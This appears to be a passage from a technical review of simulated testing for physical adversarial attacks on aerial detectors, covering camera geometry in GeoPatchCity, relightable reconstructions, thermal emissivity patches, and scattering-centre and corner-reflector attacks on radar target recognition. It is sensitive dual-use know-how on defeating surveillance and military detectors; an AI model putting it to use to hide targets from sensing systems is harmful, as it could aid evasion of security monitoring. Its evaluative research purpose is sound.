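Shrestha and colleagues built GeoPatchCity, a set of 12,562 simulated aerial images, with Unreal Engine 4.27.2 and AirSim 1.8.1. They used an AirSim mode with no aircraft or flight physics, in which the software places the camera at a commanded position and angle and renders the view. The position recorded for each image is therefore exact, whereas a real drone can only estimate its position.

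The ten target vehicles are a box truck, a truck cab and a pair each of hatchbacks, sports cars, SUVs and pickups. The camera views them from nine altitudes between 20 and 60 metres, at twelve nadir angles between 0 and 70 degrees, and from eight compass directions. The angles are 10 degrees apart up to 30 degrees and 5 degrees apart beyond that, where the apparent shape of a roof changes fastest. A random shift of up to 2 metres in altitude and 2 degrees in angle prevents identical views.

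The grid has 864 viewpoints, so showing each of the ten vehicles from every viewpoint at all three simulated times of day would take 25,920 images. GeoPatchCity has fewer than half that many, but it includes every pairing of altitude and angle.

For their patch tests, Shrestha and colleagues kept only images in which the target vehicle covered at least 900 pixels and its roof at least 250. This rule makes sense because a patch needs a visible roof, but it excludes more than half of the targets seen from 60 metres, where the median vehicle covered 694 pixels. The final evaluation used 2,534 views of three vehicles, and 1,199 of those views show the same box truck. The results therefore apply more to large or nearby vehicles than to small cars seen from high up.

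The virtual camera produces images of 1,280 × 720 pixels with a horizontal field of view of 84 degrees. Its focal length in pixels follows from half the image width and half the angle:

$$f = \frac{640}{\tan 42^\circ} \approx 710.79$$

This corresponds to a lens of about 20.9 millimetres on a 35-millimetre camera, close to the 20 millimetres of the DJI Phantom 4. Phantom drones took some of the real images in VisDrone, so the simulated views have roughly the same perspective as part of that dataset.

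### How many pixels a target receives

An object of length $L$ at distance $d$ spans $fL/d$ pixels. When the camera looks straight down, $d$ is the altitude, and each pixel covers $d/f$ metres of ground:

| View | Ground covered by one pixel | Pixels across a 2-metre object |
|---|---|---|
| GeoPatchCity, 20 m | 0.028 m | 71 |
| GeoPatchCity, 40 m | 0.056 m | 36 |
| GeoPatchCity, 60 m | 0.084 m | 24 |
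| Satellite | 0.30 m | 7 |

A camera needs at least two pixels to record one light stripe and one dark stripe. Stripes narrower than about 3 centimetres therefore blend together when seen from 20 metres, as do stripes narrower than about 8 centimetres when seen from 60 metres. In the satellite image, each stripe has to be at least 30 centimetres wide, so a 2-metre patch fits only six or seven. If software shrinks the GeoPatchCity images to 640 pixels wide before detection, the number of pixels across the object also halves, leaving 12 when the object is seen from 60 metres.

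Tilting the camera reduces the pixel count further. At 60 metres up and 70 degrees from vertical, the camera is 175 metres from the vehicle. A flat 2-metre square then spans about 8 pixels in one direction and, because of the slant, fewer than 3 in the other. It covers about 22 pixels in all, compared with about 560 when the camera is directly overhead. At a fixed altitude, the area in pixels shrinks with the cube of the cosine of the angle from vertical, because the greater distance contributes two factors of the cosine and the slant contributes one.

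### Checking the camera with markers

These calculations apply to GeoPatchCity only if the renderer follows the formula. To check this, Shrestha and colleagues placed nine square markers, each 3.11 metres wide, in the virtual scene in a grid with 10 metres between neighbours. They set the markers at slightly different heights because a flat grid makes some errors in focal length and distance hard to tell apart. They then rendered the markers from 16 viewpoints at altitudes from 8 to 120 metres, a wider range than the dataset uses. For each marker, they calculated where it should appear and measured the reprojection error, which is the distance between that point and the rendered marker.

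The check covered 115 observations and revealed a large, constant error. AirSim reported object positions in one coordinate system and placed the camera in another, and the two differed by 39.978 metres along one axis and by less than 3 centimetres along the others. The images would have looked normal, but every altitude and ground sample distance calculated from the raw positions would have been wrong. After the team corrected the offset, the mean reprojection error fell by a factor of about a thousand, to 0.873 pixels, which is 2.5 centimetres on the ground from 20 metres up and about 7 centimetres from 60 metres. When they also estimated the focal length from the markers, they got 710.50 pixels, within 0.041% of the calculated value.

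The check shows that the virtual camera behaves like an ideal camera with a perfect lens. It does not compare the virtual camera with a real DJI camera, so it could not reveal missing lens distortion. It also does not test colour, light or noise.

The dataset leaves out several parts of the imaging chain. The weather is always clear, and the camera never moves during an exposure, so there is no motion blur. The virtual camera's specification gives no noise level. Shrestha and colleagues also add each patch digitally to the finished frame, so the engine's simulated sunlight never falls on it. The lack of haze and motion blur probably makes the patches look more effective than they would be when filmed from a drone in flight, since both reduce a pattern's contrast. But haze and blur also make the vehicle harder to detect, so the direction of the error isn't certain.

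### Hand-built and reconstructed scenes

People who build a virtual scene by hand can choose every shape and material, and can move the sun or replace a car, but the work is slow. RIT's model of part of Harvard Forest in Massachusetts, which covers 700 × 500 metres and contains 750,000 plants from 42 species, took about one person-year, including site visits. RIT considers the quality of such input, rather than the simulation of light, the biggest limitation of DIRSIG, and notes that game engines have the same problem.

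Real photographs can supply part of the scene. *Texture- and Shape-based Adversarial Attacks for Vehicle Detection in Synthetic Overhead Imagery* (Yeghiazaryan, Namburu and colleagues, 2024) removes the vehicles from real overhead photographs and replaces them with computer-generated ones, at 12.5 centimetres per pixel. This gives realistic roads and gardens with little effort, but the ground is flat. A tree in the photograph cannot cast a shadow on a car that drives under it, and the shadows already in the photograph keep their original direction.

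Yeghiazaryan and colleagues also used two renderers. They optimised their camouflage with PyTorch3D, which is differentiable, so it can calculate how a small change in the camouflage would alter each pixel of the image. They then tested the result with Blender Cycles, which reproduces light more realistically but cannot perform that calculation. They used Google Maps images as backgrounds for optimisation and aerial photographs of the same places in New Zealand for testing. Testing in Blender should expose a pattern that works only because of a flaw in PyTorch3D, but not one that relies on a flaw both renderers share.

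A team can also reconstruct a whole scene from photographs. The method that has become popular for this, 3D Gaussian splatting, represents the scene as a large number of soft, semi-transparent blobs. It works in four steps:

1. Software matches details across photographs from different viewpoints, works out where each camera was, and produces a rough cloud of 3D points.
2. It places a blob at each point. Every blob has a position, a size along three axes, a rotation, an opacity and a colour that can change with the viewing direction.
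3. To render a view, it projects the blobs onto the image as flat ellipses and blends them from front to back.
4. It compares the rendered view with the real photograph and adjusts the blobs to reduce the difference, over and over again.

The blending rule gives the colour $C$ of a pixel as

$$C = \sum_i c_i\,\alpha_i \prod_{j<i}(1-\alpha_j)$$

where $c_i$ is the colour of blob $i$ and $\alpha_i$ its opacity at that pixel, counting from the front. If the nearest blob has a brightness of 0.8 and an opacity of 0.6, and a solid blob of brightness 0.2 lies behind it, the pixel's brightness is 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.4, or 0.56. The whole process is differentiable, so an attacker can use it to optimise a pattern as well as to display one.

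A reconstruction captures dirt, worn paint and cluttered surroundings that a designer might not think to include. Yuan and Zhang, for example, used reconstructed scenes and got results that closely matched physical captures. But a car will not look right from above unless the photographs show it from above, and the reconstruction also preserves the lighting from the day the photographs were taken.

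### Why relighting matters

In ordinary Gaussian splatting, each Gaussian's colour combines the colour of the paint with the light that fell on it. A shadow across a car's bonnet therefore becomes a dark stripe in the model and remains there when a user tries to simulate evening. Users can render the virtual car park from new viewpoints, but not in new weather.

*R-PGA* (Lou, Liang and colleagues, 2026) describes another problem with optimising camouflage in such a model. The colour of a blob can vary with the viewing direction, so the optimising program can give one spot on a car different colours from different viewpoints, which no ordinary printed pattern can do.

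Their solution is to store the properties of the surface separately from the light. Each blob has an albedo (its own colour, without light or shadow), a roughness, a metallic value and a direction in which its surface faces. The renderer then calculates the light that leaves the surface:

$$L_o(\omega_o) = \int_{\Omega} f_r(\omega_i, \omega_o)\, L_i(\omega_i)\,(\omega_i \cdot n)\, d\omega_i$$

Here $L_i$ is the light arriving from direction $\omega_i$, $f_r$ is the BRDF, and $n$ is the surface normal. The integral adds up the contributions from every direction above the surface. A user can change the weather or the time of day by replacing $L_i$, without changing the surface. The optimisation changes only the albedo, so the pattern has one fixed colour at each point.

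Lou and colleagues could not do this for an entire outdoor scene. The photographs showed the edges of the scene from too few angles for the software to separate material from light, and errors in shape and lighting made each other worse until the reconstruction failed completely. They therefore reconstructed only the target vehicle and repainted the background for each new lighting condition, using an image-translation network trained on images from CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. The background is a plausible guess rather than a calculation, and it partly depends on the kind of simulator whose realism the team criticises.

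Lou and colleagues rendered a camouflaged car in the CARLA simulator in six kinds of weather, from distances of 5 to 20 metres and at angles up to directly overhead. The mean AP@0.5 (average precision at an IoU of 0.5) across six detectors was 0.613 without camouflage, 0.133 with the best earlier method and 0.068 with R-PGA. Removing R-PGA's relighting step raised its score to 0.126, a larger increase than from removing either of the other two main components, which suggests that relighting made the camouflage more effective. But both the test images and the training images for the background network came from CARLA, which may have favoured R-PGA.

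They also printed the camouflage on stickers for a 1:24 model car and took about 1,200 photographs per method. AP@0.5 for the detector YOLOv3 varied strongly with the light, as a selection of the methods shows (lower values mean a more effective attack):

| Camouflage | Strong light | Normal light | Low light | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.909 | 0.913 | 0.917 | 0.913 |
| GCAC | 0.635 | 0.235 | 0.815 | 0.562 |
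| ACTIVE | 0.347 | 0.243 | 0.396 | 0.328 |
| R-PGA | 0.303 | 0.185 | 0.364 | 0.284 |

GCAC, an earlier camouflage method, was slightly more effective than ACTIVE in normal light but nearly useless in low light. A simulation with only one lighting condition could not have predicted this reversal. Even R-PGA, optimised under many kinds of light, was clearly less effective in low light than in normal light.

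R-PGA's lead over the best competing method is 0.044, smaller than the 0.061 that Lou and colleagues report. They measured the lead against RAUCA-E2E, which averaged 0.345, but ACTIVE did better than RAUCA-E2E in their own results.

The evidence is indirect for aerial trials. The photographs were taken from 20 to 50 centimetres away, equivalent to about 5 to 12 metres from a full-size car, and at only two camera elevations. Lou and colleagues also used their relightable reconstruction to design camouflage, not to predict how well it would work. They did not reconstruct the model car's surroundings, relight them and compare the predicted scores with those from the photographs, a comparison that a digital twin for testing would need.

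### The current state of the software

GeoPatchCity (2026) runs on AirSim, which has been archived and will receive no further updates, according to Microsoft Research's *Aerial Informatics and Robotics Platform*. But AirSim remains popular. *Vision-Language Navigation for Aerial Robots* (2026), a survey of drones that follow written or spoken instructions, found more published work using AirSim than any other simulator in that field. *UAV-CinePilot* (2026), on automatic filming by drone, still combines it with the much newer Unreal Engine 5.5.

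Several successors share AirSim's code or its developers:

- Project AirSim has the most direct line of descent. According to IAMAI Simulations' *Project AirSim*, former AirSim engineers continue it as open-source software on Unreal Engine 5. *Complex Autonomous UAV Task Execution and Decision-Making With s(CASP)* (2026) describes a move from AirSim to Project AirSim for better rendering and compatibility with current versions of the engine.
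- Cosys-AirSim also runs on Unreal Engine 5. Cosys-Lab's *Cosys-AirSim Settings* include colour fringing at the lens and Lumen, the engine's newer method for calculating light that bounces between surfaces.
- Colosseum is a community version that Codex Laboratories' *Welcome to Colosseum, a successor of AirSim* describes as a direct copy of AirSim's code for further development.
- AirSimExt is Microsoft's own extension. Microsoft's *Welcome to AirSimExt (aka AirSimExtensions)* links it to a research programme of DARPA, the US military's research agency.
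- CARLA-Air joins AirSim's drones to CARLA's city traffic in one program. *CARLA-Air* (2026) notes that driving simulators by themselves do not model drone flight.

The newer engines improve the scene more than the camera. IAMAI Simulations' *Supported imaging/capture camera customizations* lists Project AirSim settings for field of view, exposure, brightness curve and motion blur, but none for sensor noise or lens distortion. The motion blur setting runs from 0 to 1, with the advice that 0.25 to 0.5 "looks reasonable", so a team that wants the blur of a particular shutter speed has to work out the matching value itself. The only compression listed is lossless, so the team also has to add the losses of a real video link afterwards.

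Outside the AirSim family, *AgiPIX* (2026) presents a virtual copy of an indoor inspection drone in NVIDIA's Isaac Sim, which offers physics-based rendering. The paper describes Gazebo, a long-established robotics simulator, as generally good enough for flight dynamics but not photorealistic. Reconstructed scenes do not yet fit easily into the main drone simulators. A comparison in *Vision-and-Language Navigation for UAVs* (2026) lists AirSim, CARLA and CARLA-Air as not supporting Gaussian splatting.

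DIRSIG is still being actively developed, and *Towards 3D Scene Understanding of Gas Plumes in LWIR Hyperspectral Images* (2026) used it to produce a kind of data for which no public set of real images existed. New users have to take a three-day course. According to RIT's *Digital Imaging and Remote Sensing Image Generation*, a free edition is still available, but the institute now also asks users to join a paid membership scheme because its earlier funding model is no longer sustainable.

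## Simulating infrared and radar sensors

A virtual car park built for a colour camera stores how each surface reflects red, green and blue light. A thermal infrared camera mostly records radiation that surfaces give off, and a radar records echoes of its own pulses. Colour data is therefore of little use for simulating either sensor. In the shade, black and white ink on the same sheet of paper look nearly alike to a thermal camera, so a patch that is striking in a photograph can be almost blank in the infrared. Window glass is transparent to a colour camera but opaque to most thermal ones. Dry paper barely disturbs a radar pulse, while a small metal bracket can produce one of the brightest points in a radar image. Recolouring the visible scene would include patterns that these sensors cannot record and miss others that they would detect.

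### Thermal radiance

Emissivity, $\varepsilon$, is the amount of thermal radiation a surface emits divided by what an ideal black surface would emit at the same temperature. An opaque surface reflects the remaining share, $1-\varepsilon$, of the thermal radiation that falls on it. The radiance that reaches the sensor at a given wavelength is approximately

$$L = \tau\big[\varepsilon B(T) + (1-\varepsilon)L_{env}\big] + L_{air}$$

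where $B(T)$ is the radiance of an ideal black surface at temperature $T$, $L_{env}$ is the thermal radiation arriving from the sky and nearby objects, $\tau$ is the share that the air transmits, and $L_{air}$ is the air's own emission towards the camera. The equation for visible light also has a reflected part and a loss in the air, but there the surface emits nothing.

Suppose a car roof is at 300 K (27 °C) under a clear sky that radiates like a surface at 230 K, and ignore the air in between. Added up over all wavelengths, thermal emission is proportional to the fourth power of temperature, so the roof appears to have the temperature

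$$T_{app} = \big[\varepsilon T^4 + (1-\varepsilon)T_{sky}^4\big]^{1/4}$$

The roof has an emissivity of 0.95 and appears to be at about 297.5 K. A patch at the same real temperature with an emissivity of 0.85 appears to be at about 292.3 K, so the camera records a 5.2 K difference between two equally warm surfaces.

Low cloud can remove most of that difference. If the cloud radiates like a surface at 285 K, the roof appears to be at 299.3 K and the patch at 297.9 K, only 1.4 K apart. Simulating only a clear sky would overestimate the patch's contrast on a cloudy day nearly fourfold. A camera also records only a band of wavelengths, often 8 to 14 micrometres, so an accurate simulator has to repeat the calculation across that band.

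### What a thermal twin must track

The example takes the roof's temperature as given, but a simulator has to calculate it or copy it from a measurement. For a thin layer, the temperature follows from the heat that flows in and out:

$$C\frac{dT}{dt} = aE_{sun} + \varepsilon\,(E_{sky} - \sigma T^4) - h\,(T - T_{wind}) + q$$

Here $C$ is the layer's heat capacity per square metre, $a$ the share of sunlight it absorbs, $E_{sun}$ the sunlight and $E_{sky}$ the thermal radiation from the sky. The constant $\sigma$ converts temperature into emitted power, $h$ describes how quickly moving air at temperature $T_{wind}$ carries heat away, and $q$ is heat from below, for example from an engine. A thermal twin has to keep track of four things that a visible-light scene can mostly ignore:

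- **Heating history.** If a surface loses 16 watts per square metre for each degree of excess temperature, a steel panel 1 millimetre thick adjusts to a change in about 4 minutes. A concrete slab 10 centimetres thick takes about 3.5 hours. The car roof therefore responds to a passing cloud while the ground still holds heat from the morning, and the car can change from warmer than the ground to colder.
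- **Wind.** A roof that absorbs 480 watts per square metre and loses 16 watts per degree settles 30 K above the air temperature. If stronger wind raises the loss to 24 watts per degree, it settles at 20 K.
- **Material.** Thickness, heat capacity, emissivity and the share of sunlight absorbed all matter. So does the way a patch is attached, because a sheet with an air gap beneath it can have a different temperature from the roof.
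- **Engine heat.** A car that has just parked has a warm bonnet, and one parked since the previous evening does not. The two can look identical in a photograph.

These quantities also limit what an attacker can do. *AdvDyn* (2026) proposes a patch whose emissivity is controlled electrically, because patches that rely on heating, cooling or insulation have drifting temperatures and blurred edges. The patch can quickly change how much radiation it emits without first changing temperature. But lowering its emissivity also reduces its heat loss, so it warms up. In the clear-sky example, lowering the emissivity from 0.95 to 0.85 reduces the heat loss by about 30 watts per square metre. If every degree of warming adds 15 watts per square metre to the losses, the patch ends up 2 K warmer, which cancels about a third of the contrast. A simulator that holds the temperature fixed would therefore overestimate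 the contrast.

### Infrared attacks and the view from above

Most physical infrared attacks target detectors that look for pedestrians from ground level. Chen and Chu describe three: a board of small light bulbs that cost less than $5, patches of insulating material, and blocks of warming and cooling paste. The last two had success rates above 90%. Newer attacks also target pedestrian detectors. *Thermal Topology Collapse* (2026) proposes a single patch pattern meant to work on any pedestrian and compares it with earlier attacks. *Unleashing the Representational Power of Fourier Shapes for Attacking Infrared Object Detection* (2026) optimises the outline of a heat-blocking material that a person wears, and reports a success rate above 88% at distances beyond 25 metres.

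Low-flying drones work at similar distances, so distance alone does not make these results irrelevant. The viewing angle is a bigger problem. From directly overhead, a camera sees a person's head and shoulders, and a shape worn on the chest almost disappears. The surface also reflects different surroundings. A car roof faces the cold sky, while an upright surface faces half sky and half ground. If the ground is at 300 K and the sky at 230 K, the two emissivities in the earlier example produce a difference of only about 2.5 K on an upright surface, compared with about 5 K on a roof. In this respect, an emissivity patch could work better from above than the pedestrian results suggest.

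A parked car also lacks the steady heat source that keeps a person's skin warm. An insulating patch reliably looks colder than the person behind it, but on a car it could look colder than the roof at noon, warmer after sunset, and nearly invisible at some time in between. The pedestrian trials therefore cannot show how often a patch would fool an aerial detector over a whole day.

Chen and Chu are uncertain whether these attacks are feasible from the air, and attribute the shortage of research partly to targets being small in aerial infrared images. One recent exception is *AirflowAttack* (2026), which uses overhead infrared images. It synthesises patterns of thermal turbulence and optimises them to mislead vision-language models, which answer questions about images. The pattern resembles a natural disturbance, but an attacker would still need a way to produce that particular pattern in real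 air.

### How a radar forms an image

Synthetic aperture radar (SAR) supplies its own illumination, so it works at night and through cloud. Lemeire, Law and colleagues (2025), in *SAIPAS*, describe the imaging process in four steps:

1. The aircraft or satellite transmits a series of identical pulses as it moves along its path. The frequency rises during each pulse.
2. Objects on the ground reflect each pulse, and the echo's delay depends on the distance to the object.
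3. The receiver shifts the echoes to a lower frequency and samples them. The result is a grid of numbers, with time within a pulse along one axis and the sequence of pulses along the other.
4. A focusing algorithm combines the echoes from all the pulses into an image. The brightness of each pixel is the strength of the combined signal.

The width of the frequency band determines how finely the radar separates objects by distance. The range of angles it covers while flying past determines how finely it separates them along the flight path:

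$$p_{range} = \frac{c}{2B}, \qquad p_{cross} = \frac{c}{4f_c\sin(\phi_m/2)}$$

Here $c$ is the speed of light, $B$ the bandwidth, $f_c$ the centre frequency and $\phi_m$ the range of angles. MSTAR, a widely used set of measured images that US military research agencies collected in the 1990s, has a bandwidth of 0.59 gigahertz, a centre frequency of 9.6 gigahertz and an angular range of about 3 degrees. The formulas give resolutions of 25 and 31 centimetres, close to the stated one foot.

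Neither formula contains the distance to the target, so a radar that sweeps through the same angle records a distant car at the same resolution as a near one, although the distant car would cover fewer pixels in a photograph. Echoes weaken with distance, which makes the radar image noisier. For a radar attack, the main geometric factors are the direction of view and the shape of the target.

Each pixel in a radar image combines echoes as waves, which can reinforce or cancel each other. At 9.6 gigahertz the wavelength is 3.1 centimetres. If two equal reflectors share a pixel and their echoes arrive in step, moving one reflector 0.8 centimetres further from the radar makes the echoes cancel. A 3D model can have errors of this size and still look perfect in a visible-light image.

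### Scattering centres and impossible pixels

At high frequencies, the echo from a vehicle is approximately the sum of echoes from a limited number of points and edges, known as scattering centres. In simplified form, for small reflectors whose response changes little with angle, the total signal at frequency $f$ and viewing angle $\phi$ is

$$E(f,\phi) = \sum_i A_i\left(\frac{jf}{f_c}\right)^{\alpha_i}\exp\left[-\frac{j4\pi f}{c}(x_i\cos\phi + y_i\sin\phi)\right]$$

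where $A_i$ is the strength of a scattering centre, $x_i$ and $y_i$ its position, $j$ the imaginary unit, and $\alpha_i$ a number that depends on its shape. For a corner made of three plates $\alpha$ is 1, and for a sphere it is 0. Longer structures such as a cylinder need additional terms for length and orientation.

A digital attack on a radar image changes pixels individually, and there may be no object that could produce those changes. Even a tiny reflector appears as a bright spot surrounded by fainter sidelobes, which spread over neighbouring pixels. To darken one pixel and brighten the next, an attacker would have to add, remove or cancel echoes while leaving the other pixels as the attack requires. The object would also have to produce the right image from the aircraft's next position. *Realistic Scatterer Based Adversarial Attacks on SAR Image Classifiers* (2023) therefore restricts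 the attacker to placing a few reflecting objects near the target and calculates the image they would produce.

Peng, Peng and colleagues (2022), in *Scattering Model Guided Adversarial Examples for SAR Target Recognition*, optimised scattering centres instead of pixels. They calculated how each added centre would appear, added the result to a measured MSTAR image, and adjusted the centres' position, strength and shape until the network misidentified the vehicle. The task was recognition, so the network had to name the vehicle in a cropped image but not find it in a larger scene.

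The test used 1,000 images that all eight networks had classified correctly. One added scattering centre caused misclassification in 53.7% of cases on average, two in 77.1% and three in 87.2%. Sets of three scattering centres designed against one network were less effective on the others, and even the most vulnerable of the eight misclassified only 35.7% of the images on average.

These scattering centres are more plausible than arbitrary pixel changes, but they may still be impossible to build. The program optimised them separately for each image, so the results do not show that one fixed arrangement would work as an aircraft flies past. It could also place them in the target's radar shadow, where, as Lemeire and colleagues point out, nothing reflects the radar's signal. *SAR-AE-SFP* (2024) criticises attacks that consider scattering but not the imaging process. It changes the reflective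 properties of a 3D target and calculates the resulting echoes with the simulator RaySAR. This links the image to an object, although someone would still have to find a coating with the chosen properties.

### Corner reflectors

A corner reflector consists of three metal plates at right angles, which send a radar pulse back towards its source. In 2022 the research organisation RAND published a study of how feasible such attacks would be in practice. Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues, in *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence*, trained a detector to find and classify MSTAR vehicles that someone had inserted into larger radar scenes. They then added the calculated echo of a reflector one foot wide:

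| Test | mAP |
|---|---|
| No reflectors | 57% |
| Reflectors at random places in the scene | 57% |
| A reflector at the centre of each vehicle | 32% |
| The same, after retraining with reflectors | 56% |

The test with random placement is a useful control because it shows that reflectors elsewhere in the scene did not disrupt the detector. The recovery after retraining is weaker evidence for a general defence, because the team retrained the detector for reflectors at the centre of the vehicle and did not report how it performed with reflectors moved to one side.

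Zhang and colleagues consider reflectors a poor way to hide a vehicle, because ordinary image processing can easily find the bright spots, which could prompt someone to send a camera for a closer look. However, they did not test a physical reflector with a radar, and their simulation combined an echo calculated for the Ku band with MSTAR images from the X band, which has a longer wavelength.

The strength of a reflector's echo is very sensitive to its size. Radar cross-section measures that strength as an equivalent area. For a reflector with square plates of edge length $a$, the maximum is

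$$\sigma_{max} = \frac{12\pi a^4}{\lambda^2}$$

where $\lambda$ is the wavelength. If a modeller makes the edge 10% too long, the cross-section is too large by a factor of $1.1^4$, or 46%. The amplitude, which many radar images display, is 21% too large. Other mistakes are worse. With triangular plates of the same edge length, the maximum cross-section is only a ninth as large.

For a one-foot reflector with square plates, the formula gives about 520 square metres at a wavelength of 2.5 centimetres, close to the 500 that RAND reports. At MSTAR's wavelength it gives about 330, so the simulated reflector probably reflected more strongly than the same object would have under the radar that took the images.

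A strong echo can also dim the rest of the image, because many recognition systems rescale each image so that the brightest pixel has the value 1. A reflector five times as bright as any part of the vehicle would then make the vehicle appear a fifth as bright as usual. Peng and colleagues limited the strength of their scattering centres to avoid this. A realistic test needs the same rescaling as the system under test. Otherwise, testers may confuse the effect of a specially designed arrangement of reflectors with that of brightness alone.

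To handle an unknown flight path, Lemeire and colleagues optimise one arrangement of reflectors over many viewing directions. They calculate 15 possible signal routes within each reflector: three with one bounce, six with two and six with three. Each reflector responds strongly over about 90 degrees, so four can cover a full circle. In simulation, four reflectors fooled AConvNet 69.1% of the time when the attacker had full knowledge of the network.

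This calculation still adds the reflectors' echoes to an existing image of the vehicle. It leaves out signals that bounce from a reflector to the vehicle and back, and it doesn't account for reflectors blocking parts of the vehicle. The error may be minor for a small reflector well away from the vehicle, but it is harder to dismiss for one mounted on the hull.

### Electromagnetic simulation and physical tests since 2025

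A full simulation would calculate the vehicle, the ground and the attack together. *Fast Generation of Representative Synthetic Dataset with Salsa to Train ATR Models* (Camus, Monteux et al., 2026) shows that calculating the vehicle and ground together now takes little computing time. Its simulator, Salsa, follows rays as they bounce through a 3D scene and calculates the returning electromagnetic field at the last surface. It produced 21,600 images in about 7 minutes on one graphics card. To save time, it calculates the echoes from a single radar position at the middle of the flight path, so it leaves out changes that occur while the radar moves.

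The team used 3D models from the internet and generic materials, then trained networks only on the simulated images. On measured MSTAR images, the networks reached an accuracy of about 86%. Part of the credit belongs to the training method, which varied the noise, background and resolution and added small adversarial changes. But the team could also change one part of the simulation at a time. The simulated ground made a large difference:

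| Ground in the simulated training images | Accuracy on measured images |
|---|---|
| No echoes between vehicle and ground | 77.93% |
| Flat ground | 79.43% |
| Gently undulating ground | 82.34% |
| Smooth surface such as tarmac | 84.47% |
| Moderately rough bare soil | 86.42% |

Simulated flat ground acts too much like a mirror, so its echoes are stronger and more directional than those from a real field. Accuracy reached 87% when training mixed nine rough surfaces, with no assumption about which one was right. The networks did no better with one ray per square millimetre, which took about 7 hours to trace, than with one ray per square centimetre.

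These results matter for attacks because a reflector beside a vehicle also interacts with the ground. A simulator that omits the resulting echoes could give inaccurate results for the attack even if it models the reflector perfectly. Camus and colleagues did not simulate reflectors or other adversarial objects, so the size of that error is unknown.

The need for material data is another obstacle. *SAR-PATT* (2024) presents an attack simulated with RaySAR, but Lemeire and colleagues object that the material properties RaySAR requires are rarely available. In *Towards Physically Realizable Adversarial Attenuation Patch against SAR Object Detection*, Zhang, Qin and Wang (2026) instead weaken part of the radar signal, as an electronic jammer might. They say the method has strong potential for physical use, but this is a claim about its compatibility with jamming equipment, not a result from using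 such equipment.

According to Lemeire and colleagues, no one has yet demonstrated an adversarial attack on SAR recognition in a validated flight trial, although the literature calls many of the simulated methods "physical" attacks. Recent physical measurements cover related problems. In *Adversarial Robustness of Near-Field Millimeter-Wave Imaging under Waveform-Domain Attacks*, Dorje, Madden and colleagues (2026) recorded real clean and attack signals for the kind of scanner used to screen airport passengers. Their work shows that attack signals can be measured in radar hardware, but over a few metres and without an aircraft. In *Measurements of Test Objects for Maritime Signature Validation*, Sotirelis (2025) measured a metal calibration cylinder and scale-model ships to check simulated predictions, including the interaction with the surrounding surface. A similar measurement with a corner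 reflector next to a model vehicle would test the most doubtful part of the attack simulations.

### Paired measured and simulated images

The US Air Force Research Laboratory released the SAMPLE dataset in 2019. It contains 1,345 pairs of radar images covering ten vehicles. Each pair has a measured image and a simulated image of the same vehicle from the same angle, so researchers can test directly how well recognition carries over from simulated to measured images.

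Camus and colleagues report that Inkawhich and colleagues trained networks only on SAMPLE's simulated images and reached almost 95% accuracy on the measured ones. In a slightly less favourable test, the same approach reached only 66%.

Several features of SAMPLE make the task easier than it would be in practice. Its creators used detailed records of the real vehicles to match the 3D models to them. The images cover only 70 of the 360 degrees around each vehicle and leave out the direct front, side and rear views. According to *Robust SAR ATR on MSTAR with Deep Learning Models* (2022), the creators also shifted each measured image to line up with its simulated partner. A user in the field would have to know which vehicle the image shows to do this. However, *Soft Segmented Randomization* (2024) reports that the simulation's uniform rough background differs noticeably from the measured one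 in brightness and in speckle, the grainy pattern typical of radar images.

Moving from simulated to measured data weakens attacks more than it weakens recognition in the best case. In *Towards Assessing the Synthetic-to-Measured Adversarial Vulnerability of SAR ATR*, Peng, Peng and colleagues (2024) designed pixel changes using a network trained on either measured or simulated SAMPLE images. They applied the changes to measured images and tested eleven networks trained on measured data. The best of six attack methods had an average success rate of 79.53% when designed with measured data. With simulated data, the best rate was 42.50%, and every method lost more than 40% of its original success rate.

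High recognition accuracy is therefore not enough to validate a simulator for attacks. A network can recognise a tank from its overall pattern of bright points even if many individual pixels are wrong, but an attack may depend on those pixels. The comparison is limited because the attacks were pixel edits that did not correspond to physical objects. Reflectors produce larger and simpler changes, which might carry over better between simulated and measured images. Testing this would require paired images in which the measured scenes also contain the reflectors.

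### Keeping several sensors consistent

Zhang and colleagues recommend combining different kinds of sensor to reduce the risk from adversarial attacks. A twin can test this idea only if all its simulated sensors observe the same event. Simulating a colour camera and a depth sensor together, as in the colour-plus-depth tests of the evaluation toolkit Armory, mainly requires objects to have the same shape and position for both sensors, but adding infrared and radar requires much more.

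Every simulated object, including the attack, needs a single identity with properties for each sensor: colour for the camera, emissivity and heat capacity for the infrared, and electrical properties for the radar. A metal plate at 300 K with an emissivity of 0.1, facing a 230 K sky, would appear to be at about 240 K in the infrared. A reflector that confuses a radar detector could therefore show up as an extremely cold spot on a thermal camera. If a programmer adds the reflector only to the radar image, the simulated infrared image will lack that spot. Similarly, a printed patch that hides a car from the colour camera may also change how the car's roof heats up, and adding the patch only to the colour image would miss this effect.

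Simulated weather has to change the photographic, infrared and radar images together. Rain darkens the ground in a photograph, makes it look cooler in infrared and raises its radar reflectivity. Camus and colleagues found only minor differences in recognition between dry and wet ground, so an error in moisture that would spoil the thermal image might matter little in a radar simulation.

Timing is harder to match between the two sensors, because a camera exposes an image in a fraction of a second while a radar collects echoes over a stretch of flight. At a distance of 10 kilometres and a speed of 100 metres per second, an aircraft needs about 5 seconds to sweep through MSTAR's 3 degrees. If a car drives towards the radar at 1 metre per second meanwhile, the radar image shows it about 100 metres from its true position along the flight direction. A simulator that freezes the scene would place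 the car at the same point in both images. A detector that combines the two sensors would then have an easier task in the twin than in flight, and the test would overstate how much the second sensor protects against an attack on the first.

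## Representing an attack in the virtual scene

A useful virtual trial depends on how the software adds the attack, as well as on accurate light and sensors. The software can paste a patch into the finished image, warp it to fit a known flat surface, or make it part of the 3D scene before the simulated camera records the image. This choice determines which physical effects the trial includes and whether a program can use the same simulation to design the patch.

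### Composites, decals and rendered materials

Lian, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *CBA*, write a digital composite as

$$x^{*} = (1-M)\odot x + M\odot P$$

Here $x$ is the original image, $P$ is the patch after scaling and positioning, and $M$ is a mask that is 1 where the patch lies and 0 elsewhere. $\odot$ means pixel-by-pixel multiplication. The formula doesn't adjust the patch to the light in the photograph. If a tree's shadow has dimmed a roof to a fifth of its sunlit brightness, a white square pasted onto that roof at full brightness is five times too bright. Random brightness changes during optimisation make the patch less sensitive to such errors, but they don't put the shadow in the right place.

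Shrestha and colleagues fit a decal to the scene by using the exact camera positions in GeoPatchCity to calculate where a flat sheet on the roof would appear, then warping the patch to match. *REAP* (2022) tested this kind of warp on 11 traffic signs, photographed in four settings with and without a patch. It added the patch digitally to the clean photographs and compared the results with the photographs of real patches. A full perspective warp matched the real patches more closely than simpler geometric methods did.

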